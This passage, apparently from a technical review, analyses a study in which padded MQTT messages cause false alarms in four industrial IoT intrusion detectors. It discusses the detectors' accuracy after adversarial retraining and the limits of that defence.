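*Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* avoids this problem with an attack that sends real packets. The attacker controls a sensor that reports readings through MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol, and wants to overwhelm the security team with false alarms. The sensor sends genuine readings but adds up to three spaces to the topic name and many more spaces to the message. An ordinary MQTT server accepted the packets.

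Adding spaces to a topic name needs no gradient, and a numerical step would represent the change poorly because the detector treats the new name as a different category. The extra spaces also change the message length, the checksum and later sequence numbers together, as the protocol requires. FGSM changes each feature separately, so it would break the links between these fields.

The researchers tested the study's four detectors on 83,016 such messages. All four had correctly classified every unaltered message of this type. One detector raised false alarms on 80.19% of the crafted messages, and the other three raised false alarms on all of them.

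They then retrained each detector on crafted messages. The lowest of the three ratios, 5 crafted messages for every 100 original MQTT messages, added 4,151 messages, or about 0.2% of the whole dataset. The table gives accuracy before and after retraining at that ratio, then the result of a later test with new topic names.

| Detector | Input features | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy on new topics |
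|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCNNBiLSTM | 46 | 95% | 94% | 100% |
| CNN-LSTM-GRU | 49 | 97% | 97% | 34.7% |
| SF-CNN-LSTM | 46 | 95% | 94% | 100% |
| Hybrid CNN-LSTM | 18 | 97% | about 52% | not reported |

The researchers report that the retrained detectors classified the crafted messages correctly, but the hybrid CNN-LSTM lost about 45 points of accuracy. They suggest its small feature set as a possible reason. The hybrid takes no MQTT fields as input, so the extra spaces affect it only by changing lower-level fields such as packet length.

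That explanation seems incomplete. Before retraining, the hybrid misclassified over 99% of the crafted messages as vulnerability scans, so the two must look alike in its features. But scans make up only 2.6% of the clean test set used for DCNNBiLSTM, and ordinary MQTT traffic about 14%. If the hybrid's test data had a similar mix, misclassifying all the scans and ordinary MQTT traffic would lower accuracy by about 17 points.

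The researchers don't state whether the 52% refers to clean or crafted test data. If it refers to clean data with that mix, the detector did worse than labeling every packet benign, which would score about 71%. It must then have raised false alarms on at least a quarter of benign packets, which suggests a general failure in training or preprocessing.

Feature scaling is one possible cause, though the researchers did not test it. The crafted messages lay about five times as far from the original MQTT traffic as real attacks did. If the software rescaled the features to fit these outliers, ordinary values would have been squeezed closer together, and a detector with only 18 features would have had little other information to use. Retraining the hybrid for just as long without crafted messages, first with the same scaling and then with the original scaling, would help to separate these causes.

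DCNNBiLSTM lost only one point overall, but it recognised 51% of port scans before retraining and none afterwards. It labelled nearly all of them as denial-of-service attacks, so it would still have raised an alarm but sent analysts looking for the wrong threat. Its recall for password attacks rose from 14% to 84%, while its recall for SQL injection, an attack on databases, fell from 92% to 19%. The detector may barely distinguish these two classes, in which case any retraining could shift its predictions from one to the other. Checking this would require a control retrained on clean data alone, which the study lacks.

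### Retraining on valid examples

Adversarial retraining can still be used in these cases because the loop works with any attack that produces correctly labelled examples. Engineers can replace FGSM with word substitutions, shifted events or valid packets and leave the other steps unchanged. In the industrial study, training on a few thousand valid messages was enough for detectors to accept a kind of traffic they had misclassified almost every time.

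The test with new topics shows that this protection can be narrow. The researchers created new but plausible topic names by splitting existing ones into words and recombining the words at random. CNN-LSTM-GRU, which had learned the crafted messages with no loss of overall accuracy, raised false alarms on 65.3% of messages in this test. The new topics may not be the only cause, because the researchers also switched to two public MQTT servers, which could have changed other features of the traffic.

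The perfect scores of the other two detectors may also be misleading. None of the 14 attack classes in the training data uses MQTT, so a detector could reach 100% by treating every MQTT message as harmless. It would then accept a real attack sent over MQTT. A fair test would include malicious MQTT messages with the same extra spaces and new topics.

Retraining on valid examples covers only the kinds of edits that someone thought to include. Training on extra spaces or replaced words may not help against inserted sentences or messages sent at unusual intervals. Engineers can estimate this gap by leaving one kind of valid edit out of retraining and then testing on it, but they can't test edits that nobody has thought of.
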